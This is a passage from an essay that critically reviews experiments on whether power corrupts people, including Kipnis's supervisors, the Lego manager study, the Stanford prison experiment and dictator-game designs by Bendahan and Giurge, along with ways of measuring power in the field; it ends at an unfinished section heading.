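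Negative results are limited in a similar way, because real power could change people a great deal even if the recall task had no effect on behaviour. A person who holds power for years may gradually learn that others laugh at her jokes, that few people contradict her and that her mistakes do her little harm. Any of these experiences might change her, but writing 19 lines about a memory doesn't reproduce them.

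## Assigning people to the role of boss

Someone who has just written an essay about having power still has nobody to give orders to. Role assignment provides somebody, usually a subordinate whose work or pay the participant expects to control. Khademi and colleagues describe role-plays of this kind as typical in power research. They are also much older than the recall task, and the best-known early example is David Kipnis's 1972 experiment, *Does Power Corrupt?*

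### Kipnis's supervisors

Kipnis had 28 business students supervise workers in a simulated company. Half could raise or cut a worker's pay, or transfer or fire the worker. The other half had none of these powers and could only try to persuade the workers. Festa (1991) explains in *Leadership style and leader perceptions of subordinate attributes* that the students never saw the workers, who were supposedly in another building but were really confederates of the experimenter.

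Everyone in the experiment was a supervisor with the same title and job. The two groups differed only in their powers, so the design isolates the effect of power better than many later ones do.

Supervisors with the extra powers made more attempts to influence their workers than supervisors without them. *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) reports that only 32 of their 198 attempts (16%) relied on persuasion, compared with 100% in the other group. The other supervisors had nothing else to rely on, so the difference is weak evidence about character.

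The supervisors' opinions of the workers are more interesting, because no rule dictated them. Supervisors with powers rated their workers lower, and those without were almost three times as likely to credit the workers' own motivation for their efforts. When Kipnis asked whether they would like to meet a worker over a coffee or a coke, 35% of the supervisors with powers said yes (about 5 of 14), compared with 79% of the others (about 11 of 14). Power didn't raise the supervisors' self-esteem, although Kipnis had expected that too.

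Kipnis attributed the results to how supervisors explain their workers' obedience. If a supervisor threatens to dock a worker's pay and output rises, she will probably conclude that the threat caused the increase. A supervisor who only asked has to assume that the worker chose to try harder. Over time, the supervisor who uses threats comes to believe her workers need pushing, and she thinks less of them. He called such changes the metamorphic effects of power.

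Some of the evidence has a more ordinary explanation. A supervisor who has just handed out raises has good reason to say that the workers were responding to pay, even if power hasn't distorted her view of them. Kipnis also found that the more often supervisors with powers tried to influence their workers, the lower they rated those workers. That fits his explanation, but a supervisor who already thinks a worker is lazy will also try to influence that worker more often. Random assignment rules out this reverse explanation only for the comparison between supervisors with and without powers.

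Festa tested the explanation by telling 131 leaders to act either autocratically or democratically while two subordinates worked on a problem with them. If giving orders makes people think less of those who obey, as Kipnis proposed, the autocratic leaders should have given lower ratings, but they did not. The ratings depended instead on invented performance scores. Leaders who heard that their group had done well thought better of their subordinates and of themselves. This counts against Kipnis's explanation more than his original result, because Festa varied how leaders behaved and not what power they had over their subordinates. An earlier experiment by Kipnis and colleagues, in which groups made paper aeroplanes, had found some support for the explanation.

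MacLellan searched the literature and asked specialists, but found no published replication of the original experiment. In MacLellan's pilot study, seven participants supervised two fictitious Sudoku solvers by email, and MacLellan concluded that people now hardly use such powers. But that conclusion is based on counting only threats as a use of power, and every participant who could offer a two-dollar raise did so. We therefore can't tell from the pilot whether managers have changed since 1972. Three of the seven also openly questioned whether the subordinates existed, which is a practical problem because participants who doubt that the workers exist also have reason to doubt that they have power over anyone.

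### The Lego manager

Anderson and Berdahl published another version of role assignment in 2002, and Galinsky and colleagues adapted it for the first of their three experiments. They recruited 32 students and university staff, who arrived in groups of two or three and filled in a "Leadership Questionnaire" about their grades, past leadership positions and personality. The experimenter took the answers outside, marked them with a red pen, and came back and announced who would be the manager. The researchers had actually assigned the roles at random before anyone arrived, so the answers did not affect who became manager.

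In a separate room, the experimenter told the manager that the questionnaire showed they were the best person for the job. The manager would direct the others in building a Lego model, set the standards for the work and evaluate the builders in private. This evaluation would determine how the manager and the builders shared a $15 bonus. The builders were told that they would have no say in any of this and could not evaluate the manager.

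Before the building started, each participant sat in a cubicle and played a single simulated hand of blackjack, which the experimenter described as a pretest for a future study. In blackjack, the player tries to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. The participant held 16 and the dealer was showing a 10. A player in this position usually loses. Taking another card improves the odds, but more than two thirds of professional players decline to do so.

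Twelve of the 13 managers took a card (92%), compared with 11 of the 19 subordinates (58%). Galinsky and colleagues also had 17 other people play the hand without any roles, and 59% of them took a card. Since subordinates took a card about as often as people with no role, the difference seems to come from making people managers. The groups were small, however, and if one more manager had declined the card, neither comparison would have been statistically significant.

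The control group also differed from the managers in ways other than power. Its members had not been told they were the best person for anything, and they had no project to plan. The comparison therefore suggests that something about being made a manager encouraged people to take the card, but does not show what.

After the blackjack hand, participants answered some questions. The experimenter then announced that they had run out of time, so nobody built anything. The managers never gave an instruction, judged a builder or divided any money, so the experiment tested what people do when they expect to have power soon. Kipnis's explanation cannot apply here because it requires somebody to obey.

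On a manipulation check scored from 0 to 6, managers averaged 5.21 and subordinates 1.43. But the questions were about who was in charge of directing the task, evaluating people and allocating the money, so the scores don't show how powerful the managers felt either.

### What comes with the job

The most obvious confound in this procedure is the compliment. Hearing that you were picked as a leader based on a test could make you more confident, and confident people may be more willing to take a card. The builders had apparently just done worse on the same test.

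An experimenter could avoid the compliment by drawing lots in front of everyone, but this might also make the manager's power seem less legitimate, or deserved. *Notes on the Psychology of Power* quotes a paper in which Lammers and colleagues varied power and legitimacy separately and found that power led to moral hypocrisy, or judging others more harshly than oneself, only when people thought the power was legitimate. (Diederik Stapel, a co-author, later admitted to fabricating data in other work, though Lammers reports that a committee cleared this paper.) All the managers in the Lego experiment believed they had earned their position, so the results may not apply to people who get power by luck or by force.

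A manager also tends to have more status than a builder. Fast, Halevy and Galinsky (2012) separated power from status by giving some participants power in a role that others looked down on. They expected these participants to treat others badly, because low status is unpleasant and power frees people to act on their feelings. Medical Xpress (2011) reports that participants with power but little status chose more demeaning tasks for a partner than the other participants did. If so, experiments that give power only to respected managers may underestimate how badly power can make people behave when they lack respect.

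Assigning people to the role of manager also brings in their beliefs about what managers are supposed to do. In *Social Irresponsibility in Management*, Armstrong (1977) had groups play the managers of a company that sold a dangerous drug. None of the 57 groups who played the standard version withdrew it, and 79% took active steps to keep it on the market. Yet 97% of people who answered a questionnaire called this decision irresponsible. Having power may have made the players callous, but it is at least as plausible that they protected the company because they thought managers are supposed to. Armstrong blamed the role, and tried changing it so that managers would feel responsible to everyone the firm affected.

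Responsibility can change what power appears to do. In *When Power Does Not Corrupt*, Overbeck and Park (2001) had participants exchange emails in high-power or low-power roles, such as professor and student. In two studies, those with power were better at individuating the people who depended on them, which means telling them apart and remembering who had said what. In a third, the researchers added a task that directed the powerful participants' responsibility towards the organization, and their judgement of individuals got worse. The powerful participants decided the outcome in all three studies, but what they thought they were responsible for changed, so neither result should be treated as the real effect of power.

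Galinsky and colleagues note that the managers' evaluations would also affect the managers' own share of the bonus. The managers therefore expected some personal power as well as social power, and the experiment cannot show which of the two made them take the card.

### Taking the role to heart

Power may lead participants to make the script their own, so it may be more than a nuisance that they act out for the experimenter while their own inclinations stay the same. In *I Am My (High-Power) Role*, Joshi and Fast (2013) argue that people like having power and therefore identify more with roles that provide it. Someone who identifies with a role counts its goals and expected traits as part of who they are.

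In the first experiment, 98 students worked in pairs, one playing a teacher and the other a student. The "student" wrote an essay about an oil spill, and the two then improved it together. Either partner could be given the power to evaluate the other and decide how to split a possible $25 prize. Teachers who controlled the prize identified with the role of teacher more strongly than those who did not (5.26 against 4.34 on a seven-point scale). Participants in the student role showed no such difference in how strongly they described themselves as students, presumably because they really were students. But those who controlled the prize were quicker to press a key marked "me" when they saw words such as "pupil" (0.80 seconds against 1.02).

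This design avoids a weakness of the Lego procedure by varying title and power separately. A powerful student and a powerful teacher have the same control over the money but quite different scripts for how to behave.

The second experiment tested whether people also adopt a role's expected traits. Joshi and Fast gave 145 students a description of a job as a human resources manager, in which either the manager had power over colleagues or colleagues had power over the manager. The description also said that the job required either competence, such as assertiveness and analytical ability, or warmth, such as compassion. Participants then tried to identify the emotions in photographs of faces.

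| Average score for recognizing emotions | High-power role | Low-power role |
|---|---|---|
| Job requires competence | 19.45 | 20.74 |
| Job requires warmth | 20.19 | 19.26 |

When the job required competence, participants in the high-power role read faces worse than those in the low-power role, which fits the usual finding that power makes people less attentive to others. When the job required warmth, the high-power participants read faces slightly better, although this difference narrowly missed significance (p = .06). Changing the job description thus seems to have reversed the effect of power.

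The table only partly supports Joshi and Fast's conclusion that powerful people take on the expectations of their role. Asking for warmth raised the high-power group's scores by 0.74 and lowered the low-power group's by 1.48. Two thirds of the reversal therefore comes from the low-power group, and the theory doesn't explain why they got worse at reading faces after hearing that their job called for compassion. Participants also only read about the job and wrote a few sentences about it, which is closer to imagining a role than to managing anyone.

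Even so, the experiment shows why researchers can't assume that a manager role adds the same thing to every study. If one researcher describes the manager as a tough decision-maker, another describes a considerate one, and they get opposite results, the job descriptions may be responsible.

### Feeling powerful and feeling responsible

People who hold a powerful role may not feel powerful. Tost argues that a role without control over resources is only a title, because its holder cannot make unwilling people comply. In a review, Bugental and Lewis describe how even people with real control can feel powerless.

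Tost distinguishes two psychological forms of power: the conscious judgement that one can influence others, and a network of learned associations that may affect people without their noticing. The recall task relies on this network. A job can also activate it when other people defer to the jobholder or when the jobholder must act assertively, such as by setting goals or allocating a budget. Tost therefore expects high rank to activate the network fairly often.

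The number of people who report to a manager is a poorer guide. A manager with twelve subordinates assigns more work than a manager with two, but she also faces demands from more people and depends on more people to get it done. Tost also doubts that seats on influential committees are a good guide, because members spend much of their time bargaining and attending to what others want.

In a theoretical article, Tost predicts that managers who are consciously aware of their power will tend to feel responsible for others and so respond more to their views and needs. Tost also expects this awareness to bring to mind power's associations with assertiveness, so the same manager could become both more decisive and more considerate. Overbeck and Park's emails fit these predictions better than they fit the idea that power simply makes people selfish. Tost suspects that the usual methods of studying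 felt power have hidden its link with responsibility.

A manager's rank is stable, but the cues that activate ideas about power come and go. Tost allows that a promotion could be such a cue. Participants in the Lego experiment had been promoted only minutes earlier, so their behaviour may be a better guide to how people react to gaining power than to how they behave after holding it for years. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people before and after a promotion.

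### The Stanford guards

The best-known role assignment in psychology is also a warning about giving participants scripts. In August 1971 Philip Zimbardo, a psychologist at Stanford University, randomly divided 24 male students into guards and prisoners for a simulated prison in a basement. He had planned to run it for two weeks but stopped on the sixth day, after guards had forced prisoners to do push-ups and sleep on concrete, and had refused to let them use the toilet. Zimbardo concluded, as many others have, that too much power can turn ordinary people into tyrants.

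Thibault Le Texier examined the archives of the Stanford prison experiment and published a much less flattering account of it in 2019. The experimenters had told the guards beforehand what sort of atmosphere to create, supplied many of the rules, and urged a guard who was holding back to be tougher. The guards did not know they were also subjects. It is therefore hard to say how much of their cruelty came from having power and how much from doing what they thought the researchers wanted.

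Zimbardo and his colleague Craig Haney answered this kind of objection by reporting, in a passage Festa quotes, that the guards saved their most sadistic behaviour for when they thought the experimenters weren't watching. This suggests that some guards went further than anyone had asked. But a guard who has accepted that the study needs a harsh prison may be harsh even when he isn't watched, and he might well hide excesses he expects the experimenters to stop.

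Scientific American's *An Important but Rarely Discussed Lesson of the Stanford Prison Experiment* describes another explanation, Maria Konnikova's view that the participants followed their existing expectations of prison, and adds that power doesn't corrupt everyone equally. When Steve Reicher and Alex Haslam set up another simulated prison for the BBC, broadcast in 2002, the guards did not take naturally to the role.

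The instructions in the Lego experiment were much milder, but the experimenters wrote those too. A manager who had just heard them may have felt that hesitating over a card would not fit the role.

### What a role adds to a memory

Unlike essay writers, the Lego managers had met the people they expected to direct, and if the session goes ahead, the experimenter can watch how managers treat their subordinates. Role assignment also doesn't depend on memory, so people who have rarely been in charge can take part on the same terms as everyone else. The two procedures may not be interchangeable, though. Tost cites an experiment with Johnson in which changing people's position and changing how powerful they felt could affect behaviour differently.

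Experimenters can avoid several of these weaknesses. They can give everyone the same title and vary only the powers, as Kipnis did, let managers use those powers before measuring anything, and make sure the subordinates are real people with something to lose. But participants who play a boss will still bring ideas about how bosses behave, and the experimenter's instructions will add more. The simplest way to reduce this problem is to drop the title and give one participant a decision that determines how much money another takes home.

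## Giving people real control over others' money

Economists already had an experiment that lets one person decide what another takes home without assigning anyone the role of boss. In the dictator game, which Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler described in 1986, one participant divides a sum of money with a stranger, who can't refuse or retaliate. Economists have mostly used the game to study generosity, because a purely selfish person would keep everything and many people don't.

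Every decider in the ordinary game has the same power, so researchers can't use the game to study how power affects people. To do that, they have to give some deciders more power than others, by varying how many people's pay depends on the decision or which divisions the rules allow. It also matters whether deciders can enrich themselves. In Khademi and colleagues' lottery-ticket design, for example, the allocator can't keep any tickets and so has no chance to be greedy.

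### One follower or three, three options or four

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, varied how many followers a leader had and how many options she could choose from. The design follows the definition of power that Antonakis, one of the researchers, had proposed with Sturm. More options give the leader more discretion, and the followers are the people over whom she can enforce her will.

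The first experiment involved 478 students recruited from three classes at a Swiss business school, 162 of whom were randomly chosen as leaders. Each leader had one or three followers and chose once from a list of three or four ways to pay everyone. Leaders sat in the same room as their followers but did not know which people were theirs. Payoffs were in points, with 100 points worth $5.60.

| Leader's choice | Leader gets | A single follower gets | Each of three followers gets |
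|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 220 | 190 | 190 |
| Prosocial | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| Antisocial | 270 | 130 | 170 |
| Very antisocial (only with four options) | 370 | 10 | 130 |

Leaders saw none of these labels except "default". Their instruction sheet described the other options as changes, such as 50 points more for the leader and 60 fewer for the follower. Compared with the default, both antisocial options took six points from the followers for every five they gave the leader, which reduced the group's total. This ratio was the same in every condition. Bendahan and colleagues counted either antisocial choice as corruption.

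An estimated 39% of leaders with one follower and three options chose an antisocial option. The estimate was 61% with three followers, 59% with four options, and 78% with both. Adding followers therefore seemed to matter about as much as adding an option.

The researchers tested the manipulation on a separate sample of 90 people, who read a description of one version of the game and rated the leader's power from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.69 for a leader with one follower and three options, 5.20 with three followers, and 5.77 with three followers and a fourth option. Even the "low-power" leader seemed fairly powerful to these raters, and she was, since she set her follower's pay and he could do nothing about it. The experiment therefore compares more power with less, and can't show how much going from no power to some power matters.

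### Breaking a norm they had endorsed

Taking extra money is more clearly corrupt if the leader has already agreed that leaders shouldn't. In the second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues asked participants which option a "responsible leader" should choose, before anyone knew who would lead. The default won 80.74% of the votes, the prosocial option 15.93% and the antisocial option 3.33%. The researchers announced the results to everyone, so a leader who wanted to please them had good reason to show restraint.

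The final sample was 240 students, 168 of whom became leaders. The leaders made 15 decisions in three stages of five rounds, with 100 points now worth $2. Every leader began with one follower and three options. In Stage 2, 72 randomly chosen leaders received two more followers, and in Stage 3 they also received the very antisocial option. The other 96 kept one follower and three options throughout.

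| Leader's choice | Leader gets | A single follower gets | Each of three followers gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Prosocial | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Antisocial | 150 | 10 | 50 |
| Very antisocial (high power, Stage 3) | 250 | Not available | 10 |

Almost all the leaders had said that a responsible leader would choose the default or prosocial option. Of these, 46.81% of the low-power group kept to that standard throughout Stages 2 and 3, compared with 19.40% of the high-power group. Even in the low-power group, controlling one person's pay in private, ten times in a row, was enough for over half of the leaders to break their own standard at least once.

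The two groups also differed a little in Stage 1, when they still had the same power, so the change over time is better evidence than the totals. The table shows the estimated chance that a leader chose antisocially in all five rounds of a stage, or in none.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High power: all five rounds | 20% | 25% | 39% |
| High power: no rounds | 40% | 34% | 22% |
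| Low power: all five rounds | 14% | 13% | 15% |
| Low power: no rounds | 50% | 51% | 49% |

Low-power leaders barely changed, which rules out people getting greedier with practice. Among high-power leaders, the increase was borderline after they received more followers (p = .06) but clear after they received the very antisocial option (p < .001). Most of the apparent corruption therefore appeared when leaders also got the chance to gain three times as much.

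Bendahan and colleagues had measured the students' honesty with a personality questionnaire some weeks earlier. Honest leaders chose fewer antisocial options at the start, but extra power increased their number of such choices about as much as it did for other leaders. The researchers conclude that honesty did not shield leaders from corruption. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because honest leaders still chose fewer antisocial options at the end. The correlation between honesty and antisocial choices was −0.30 in Stage 1 and −0.22 in Stage 3.

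The researchers had also measured testosterone in saliva. The estimated effect of power on the growth in antisocial choices was more than twice as large for leaders with high testosterone (1.91) as for those with low testosterone (0.81). Men's levels averaged more than five times women's, so this largely compares some men with some women, although the analysis adjusts for sex. Testosterone was not randomly assigned, so something correlated with it could be responsible. The interaction was also found in a sample of only 168 people and needs replicating before anyone uses it to select managers.

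### A model of the leader's choice

Bendahan and colleagues explain their results with a small model of the leader's utility, meaning how well off she is once her conscience is counted along with her money:

U(x) = L + l·x − c(p)·max(x − n, 0)

Here L is the money the leader starts with, x is how much she takes, and l is what she gains from each unit taken. The norm n is the most that people around her would accept her taking. Taking up to n causes her no psychological discomfort, but each unit beyond n causes an amount c(p), where p is her power. The expression max(x − n, 0) is how far she exceeds the norm, or zero if she doesn't.

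The model links power to corruption only by assuming that c falls as p rises. The researchers did not measure c, but based this assumption on earlier findings that powerful people pay less attention to norms and to the people below them.

In the experiments, the leader gains 5 for each unit she takes and her followers lose 6. The table uses these payoffs to compare a leader whose cost of exceeding the norm (c) is 7 per unit with one whose cost is 3. Both values of c, the norm of 2 and the maximum of 10 are illustrative.

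| Units taken | Leader's extra money | Followers' loss | Change in utility if c = 7 | Change in utility if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 24 | 6 | 14 |
| 10 | 50 | 60 | −6 | 26 |

If c is 7, every unit beyond the norm earns the leader 5 and costs her 7, so she stops at 2. If c is 3, every further unit leaves her better off by 2, so she continues to 10. She earns 40 more than if she had stopped at the norm, and her followers lose 48 more. If power reduced her cost from 7 to 3, then it corrupted her in a precise sense, because she now does something she would previously have refused to do for the same money.

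The norm itself may also change. *Normative Acceptance of Power Abuse* describes a laboratory experiment in which one member of each community could punish the others. People generally agreed that it was inappropriate for this person to contribute too little while forcing others to contribute more. But powerless members who happened to experience this behaviour judged it less inappropriate. If something similar happens in organizations, the norm would come to permit more over time, and leaders could take more without feeling that they had broken it.

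### A longer menu

A leader can also take more without any change in c or n. Suppose her cost is always 3, but the rules at first let her take at most 4 units, so she takes 4. When the limit rises to 10, she takes 10, and her followers' loss rises from 24 to 60. She was willing to take 10 all along, but an observer would think that gaining power had made her greedier.

This explains why leaders might take larger amounts, but Bendahan and colleagues counted how often leaders took anything beyond the default. In their formula, a leader with a constant c either stops at the norm, however high the maximum is, or takes the maximum. Adding larger options would therefore not make a restrained leader start taking more than the default. To account for that change, the rival explanation needs a different assumption about guilt. Suppose breaking the norm at all would feel as bad to a leader as losing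 80 points, whatever amount she takes. She'll turn down the antisocial option, which offers 50 points more than the default, but accept the very antisocial one, which offers 150 more. She would then be counted as newly corrupt once the larger option was available, even though her conscience hadn't changed.

*Does power corrupt the mind?* (Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, 2019) reports choice counts that help to test this. The experiment used the same four conditions and the same points with students at another European university, and analysed 149 leaders. The table shows the percentage who chose either antisocial option in each experiment. The figures for the earlier experiment are estimates from a statistical model, while those for the later one are raw percentages.

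| Condition | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% (10 of 42) |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% (9 of 34) |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% (23 of 43) |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% (14 of 30) |

The effect of a fourth option replicated, but the effect of more followers did not. Giurge and colleagues suggest that their smaller sessions may have changed how leaders saw the situation. Their groups were also small enough for a moderate effect to go undetected.

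The individual choices are more revealing. The ordinary antisocial option attracted 25% of the leaders who had three options and 29% of those who had four, so its popularity hardly changed. The increase came almost entirely from the 22% who chose the very antisocial option. This is roughly what one would expect if many people who won't break a norm for 50 points will do so for 150. (A fixed cost can't be the whole explanation, because it gives nobody a reason to settle for 50 when 150 is available, and 21 leaders did.)

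The counts are also evidence against another worry that Giurge and colleagues raise, that an extreme option makes the ordinary antisocial one look moderate. If that were the main reason for the increase, leaders should have moved to the ordinary option.

They suggest that future experiments give the three-option group the very antisocial option in place of the ordinary one, so that both groups could take the same maximum. If leaders with four options still took more, having more choice would itself seem to matter. If the difference disappeared, the temptation of a larger maximum would be the more likely explanation for the original result.

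### More people to take from

Adding followers avoids this problem because the leader's own possible gains stay the same, but it reduces the harm to each follower. In the first experiment, the antisocial option takes 60 points from a single follower, or 20 from each of three. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may have felt they were doing less harm to each individual.

A dislike of inequality would then be enough to produce the result. Suppose a leader subtracts, say, half a point from her payoff for every point she is ahead of her average follower.

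| Option | Value to her with one follower | Value to her with three followers |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 220 − 15 = 205 | 220 − 15 = 205 |
| Prosocial | 210 − 0 = 210 | 210 − 0 = 210 |
| Antisocial | 270 − 70 = 200 | 270 − 50 = 220 |

The leader chooses the prosocial option with one follower and the antisocial option with three, even though her attitude to inequality is the same in both cases. Her choice changes because the antisocial option leaves her 140 points ahead of one person in the first case and 100 points ahead of each of three people in the second.

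*Generous with individuals and selfish to the masses* (Alós-Ferrer, García-Segarra and Ritschel, 2022) reports a similar result on a larger scale, with 640 participants from a standard student sample. In its Big Robber game, a participant could take up to half the earnings of 16 other people, about 100 euros in total, or a smaller share, or nothing. More than half of those given this chance took the maximum, and almost nobody took nothing. Yet in ordinary games with one partner, including the dictator game, the participants were about as generous as people usually are.

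According to the University of Zurich, aversion to inequality can explain the contrast, because a given gain requires a smaller percentage difference when the money comes from many people. If so, giving leaders more followers makes them more willing to take money without necessarily making them worse people. The total harm may still be enormous. Bendahan and colleagues compare their game to leaders raiding public funds, where each taxpayer loses very little.

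It is hard to add people to a dictator game without changing something else the leader cares about. The researchers considered keeping each follower's loss constant, but at a fixed ratio of gains to losses, a leader with three followers would then gain three times as much as a leader with one. The experiment could not separate the effect of having more followers from the effect of having more to gain.

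### Moral reasoning outside the game

Giurge and colleagues also gave every leader the same second task, which could therefore reveal a change in dispositions. Leaders completed a standard test of moral reasoning after learning about their followers and options but before choosing a payoff. The test covered three dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should give a patient in pain an overdose of painkillers. For each dilemma, leaders rated and ranked 12 considerations by importance. Their score was the percentage of weight they gave to principled considerations, such as justice and the good of everyone.

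Leaders with three followers scored about 6.6 percentage points (about half a standard deviation) lower than leaders with one. The number of options made no reliable difference. Because the doctor's dilemma is the same for everyone, neither a larger temptation nor a smaller harm per follower can directly explain the drop. The drop is therefore some of the better evidence that having real power over people changes how leaders think.

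Still, having more followers worsened leaders' moral reasoning without increasing how much they took, while having more options increased taking without affecting moral reasoning. Giurge and colleagues report suggestive evidence of an indirect path, in which more followers led to less principled reasoning and then to more selfish choices. But the path was no longer statistically significant after they added controls such as age, gender and education. Among the 51 leaders for whom the researchers had recorded session size, those with three followers also tended to be in larger sessions.

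The options result is easier to interpret. Leaders with a fourth option took more but reasoned about right and wrong much as the others did, as one would expect if the option gave them an opportunity without changing their character. However, the moral reasoning test asked about hypothetical doctors, so it could miss a change in how leaders treat their followers.

The researchers excluded 14 leaders from their analysis of this experiment because small sessions compromised anonymity. When they put these leaders back, the effect of options on selfish choices was no longer significant, perhaps because people take less when they might be identified.

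### Holding on to the decision

The leaders in these experiments received their power by chance and couldn't give it away. In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) studied whether people keep control over a decision when giving it up would earn them more.

In their game, a principal and an agent must choose one of 36 cards representing business projects. One card lies face up and pays each of them 10 points. Of the 35 face-down cards, one is best for the principal, another is best for the agent, and the rest pay nothing. The principal starts with the right to choose the card and can hand that right to the agent. The player without it can only recommend a card. Each player can spend points on searching, and spending more raises their chance of learning what every card is worth.

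In the version most favourable to delegating, the principal earned 40 points from her own best card and 35 from the agent's. Delegating therefore risked only 5 points, and it gave the agent good reason to search harder. In theory, a principal who wants to maximise her earnings would always delegate here. Principals delegated in 42.7% of rounds, and in 35.5% of rounds in a second version where delegating should also have earned them more. Those who delegated earned more than those who kept control, by 44.5% in the first version and 30.4% in the second.

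Misjudging the agent doesn't explain why principals kept control so often. Fehr and colleagues asked principals how hard they expected the agent to search, then calculated what each should have expected to earn by delegating and searching sensibly herself. In 92% of the cases where principals kept control in the first version, their own forecasts implied that they would have done better to delegate. Inexperience explains only part of this behavior. In a separate treatment with 50 rounds and a greater reward for delegating, principals still delegated in only 56.5% of the last 25 rounds.

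The researchers think people particularly dislike being overruled. Some principals delegated, learned which card was best for them, and then had to accept the agent's favourite. Others learned nothing and accepted the same card for the same pay. The overruled principals were less likely than the others to delegate in the next round, perhaps because they regretted giving up a decision they could have made well.

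The decision right also affected how much people searched. Players with the right searched more than was profitable, while between 30% and 50% of those without it did not search at all, even though a little searching cost almost nothing.

It is less clear that these principals wanted power over the agent. A principal who keeps the decision controls the agent's earnings, but she also avoids depending on him for her own. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, found that a large majority of participants valued decision rights beyond the money they brought. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, then ran experiments in France and Japan to try to separate the motives. Self-reliance had a significant effect, but the desire for power and the desire for independence from others did not.

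Other experiments do find that some people value power for its own sake. In *Preferences for Power*, Pikulina and Tergiman let people accept lower pay in return for determining what others received, with no benefit to themselves. A substantial fraction did so, and how much they valued this power depended on how much discretion it gave them. In *The Allures of Power*, Gidseg (2025) sorted participants into four types by how they behaved towards power, and also found that many valued it for its own sake. These findings could be compatible with those of Ferreira and colleagues if some people strongly want power over others and most don't, since an average can hide such a group.

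Random assignment lets researchers fairly compare leaders who have more power with those who have less, but if tastes for power differ this much, it also gives power to many people who would never have paid for it.

### What the leaders could not do

The money in these games was real, but the amounts were modest. Leaders in the first experiment by Bendahan and colleagues earned about $12 to $21 for roughly 15 minutes, and those in the second averaged $59.21. This is good pay for a student, but it gives us little evidence about how someone would act if they could steal a fortune. Small stakes could make people more willing to take money, because nobody is badly hurt, or less willing, because there is little to gain.

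More importantly, the experimenter permitted everything the leaders did. The instruction sheet listed the very antisocial option. At worst, a leader who chose it went against an opinion poll, and the reported poll results cover only the three basic options. Some students probably reasoned that an experimenter who offers an option doesn't mind if they choose it, an excuse that embezzlers don't have.

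Leaders couldn't take more than the menu allowed. In the second experiment, the researchers added a fourth option for high-power leaders at a set time. These leaders couldn't create a fifth, falsify the accounts or prevent the experimenter from ending the game. The results therefore show how people use power that someone else has granted and limited, not whether they would try to extend it.

Leaders didn't have to fear being caught either. Bendahan and colleagues suggest adding a known chance that leaders will be caught and lose heavily. This would bring the game closer to experiments on accountability, in which people expect to answer for their decisions.

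They also propose a design that would solve much of the problem with menus and followers. A leader would start with one follower and a fixed set of options for paying that follower. The researchers would then give her more power by adding other followers and other options. If she then treated the first follower worse, neither a longer menu nor a smaller loss per person could explain it.

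## Measuring rank and power outside the laboratory

Leaders in the payoff games held power briefly, over small sums, and risked no punishment for how they used it. A government minister may hold power for a decade, oversee a budget of millions and go to prison for stealing from it. Researchers can't randomly assign people to such positions, so in the field they compare people who already differ in power, or follow people as their power changes. Both methods require measuring how much power each person has.

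### Position and the feeling of power

The simplest measures of position are a person's job level and number of subordinates. Employers already record both, and neither depends on how anyone feels. But both are crude. Two department heads may have the same job level even though only one can hire and fire, and Tost's doubts about counting subordinates apply here too.

Job level can't distinguish between chief executives, who all hold the top position. In 1992 the management scholar Sydney Finkelstein proposed measuring top executives' power from four sources. Structural power comes from titles and relative pay, ownership power from shares and ties to the founder, expert power from experience across the business, and prestige power from an elite education and seats on other boards. An index built from these sources would distinguish a chief executive who founded her company and owns a third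 of it from one who owns no shares and whose board could easily dismiss him. But the prestige items arguably measure status rather than control, so if executives who score highly take more risks, control may not be the reason.

Other researchers ask people how powerful they feel. The usual questionnaire is the Sense of Power Scale, which Anderson, John and Keltner published in 2012. *Discrepancies Between Explicit Feelings of Power and Implicit Power Motives*, a study of women with anorexia, used a version in which people rated eight statements, such as "I think I have a great deal of power", from 1 to 6. Some statements are reversed, so that a person who agrees with everything doesn't get a high score.

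The scale measures how powerful someone generally feels, and it may not respond to a brief change of circumstances. In *The Source of Power Matters*, men in a military setting imagined a woman who ranked either below or above them. Those who imagined outranking her felt more powerful at that moment (2.9 against 2.2 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.47), but the two groups' general sense of power was almost identical (5.4 against 5.5). The scale might still detect a real promotion, which is a bigger change than imagining a junior colleague.

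Researchers need to ask about the present moment to catch a change as it happens. Participants in the anorexia study also marked a line running from no power to high power. The researchers placed it between questions about energy and strength to disguise its purpose. *Redefining power in social psychology*, an overview of recent work, describes the Episodic Empowerment Scale, a newer questionnaire by Bartholomaeus and colleagues that measures how people feel when they gain or lose power, which may differ from how they feel after having had power for years.

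### Power in daily life

Smith and Hofmann (2016), in *Power in everyday life*, measured both position and felt power by surveying 210 American adults at five random times a day for three days. Each time, participants reported how powerful they felt and whether they had power over someone, someone had power over them, or neither. Participants decided for themselves what counted as power. They completed about 79% of the surveys.

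According to Medical Xpress' *How individuals experience the psychological effects of power and powerlessness* (2016), most of the moments participants described over three days involved no difference in power, but 83% of participants experienced one at least once. Almost half had power over somebody at some point. Age was the only demographic characteristic consistently related to how much power people experienced; older people experienced more.

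People reported worse moods, more stress and more helplessness when someone had power over them than when they had power over someone else. Lacking power worsened these feelings more than having power improved them. Participants who had power also felt closer to others and more responsible for them.

Repeated surveys let researchers compare the same person at different moments, so stable differences in personality matter less. But the moments also differ in ways other than power. A mother who reports having power at six in the evening may be feeding her children, and she would probably feel close to them and responsible for them whether or not she thought of herself as powerful.

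Smith and Hofmann also found that felt power and position were strongly related but had independent effects. Some people felt powerful even while they said that someone had power over them. However, participants reported both their position and how powerful they felt, and people who feel powerful may be more likely to say they had power in a conversation. This could explain part of the relation, so the study can't show how closely objective and subjective power go together. A meta-analysis now addresses that question.

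### Rank, infidelity and the selection problem

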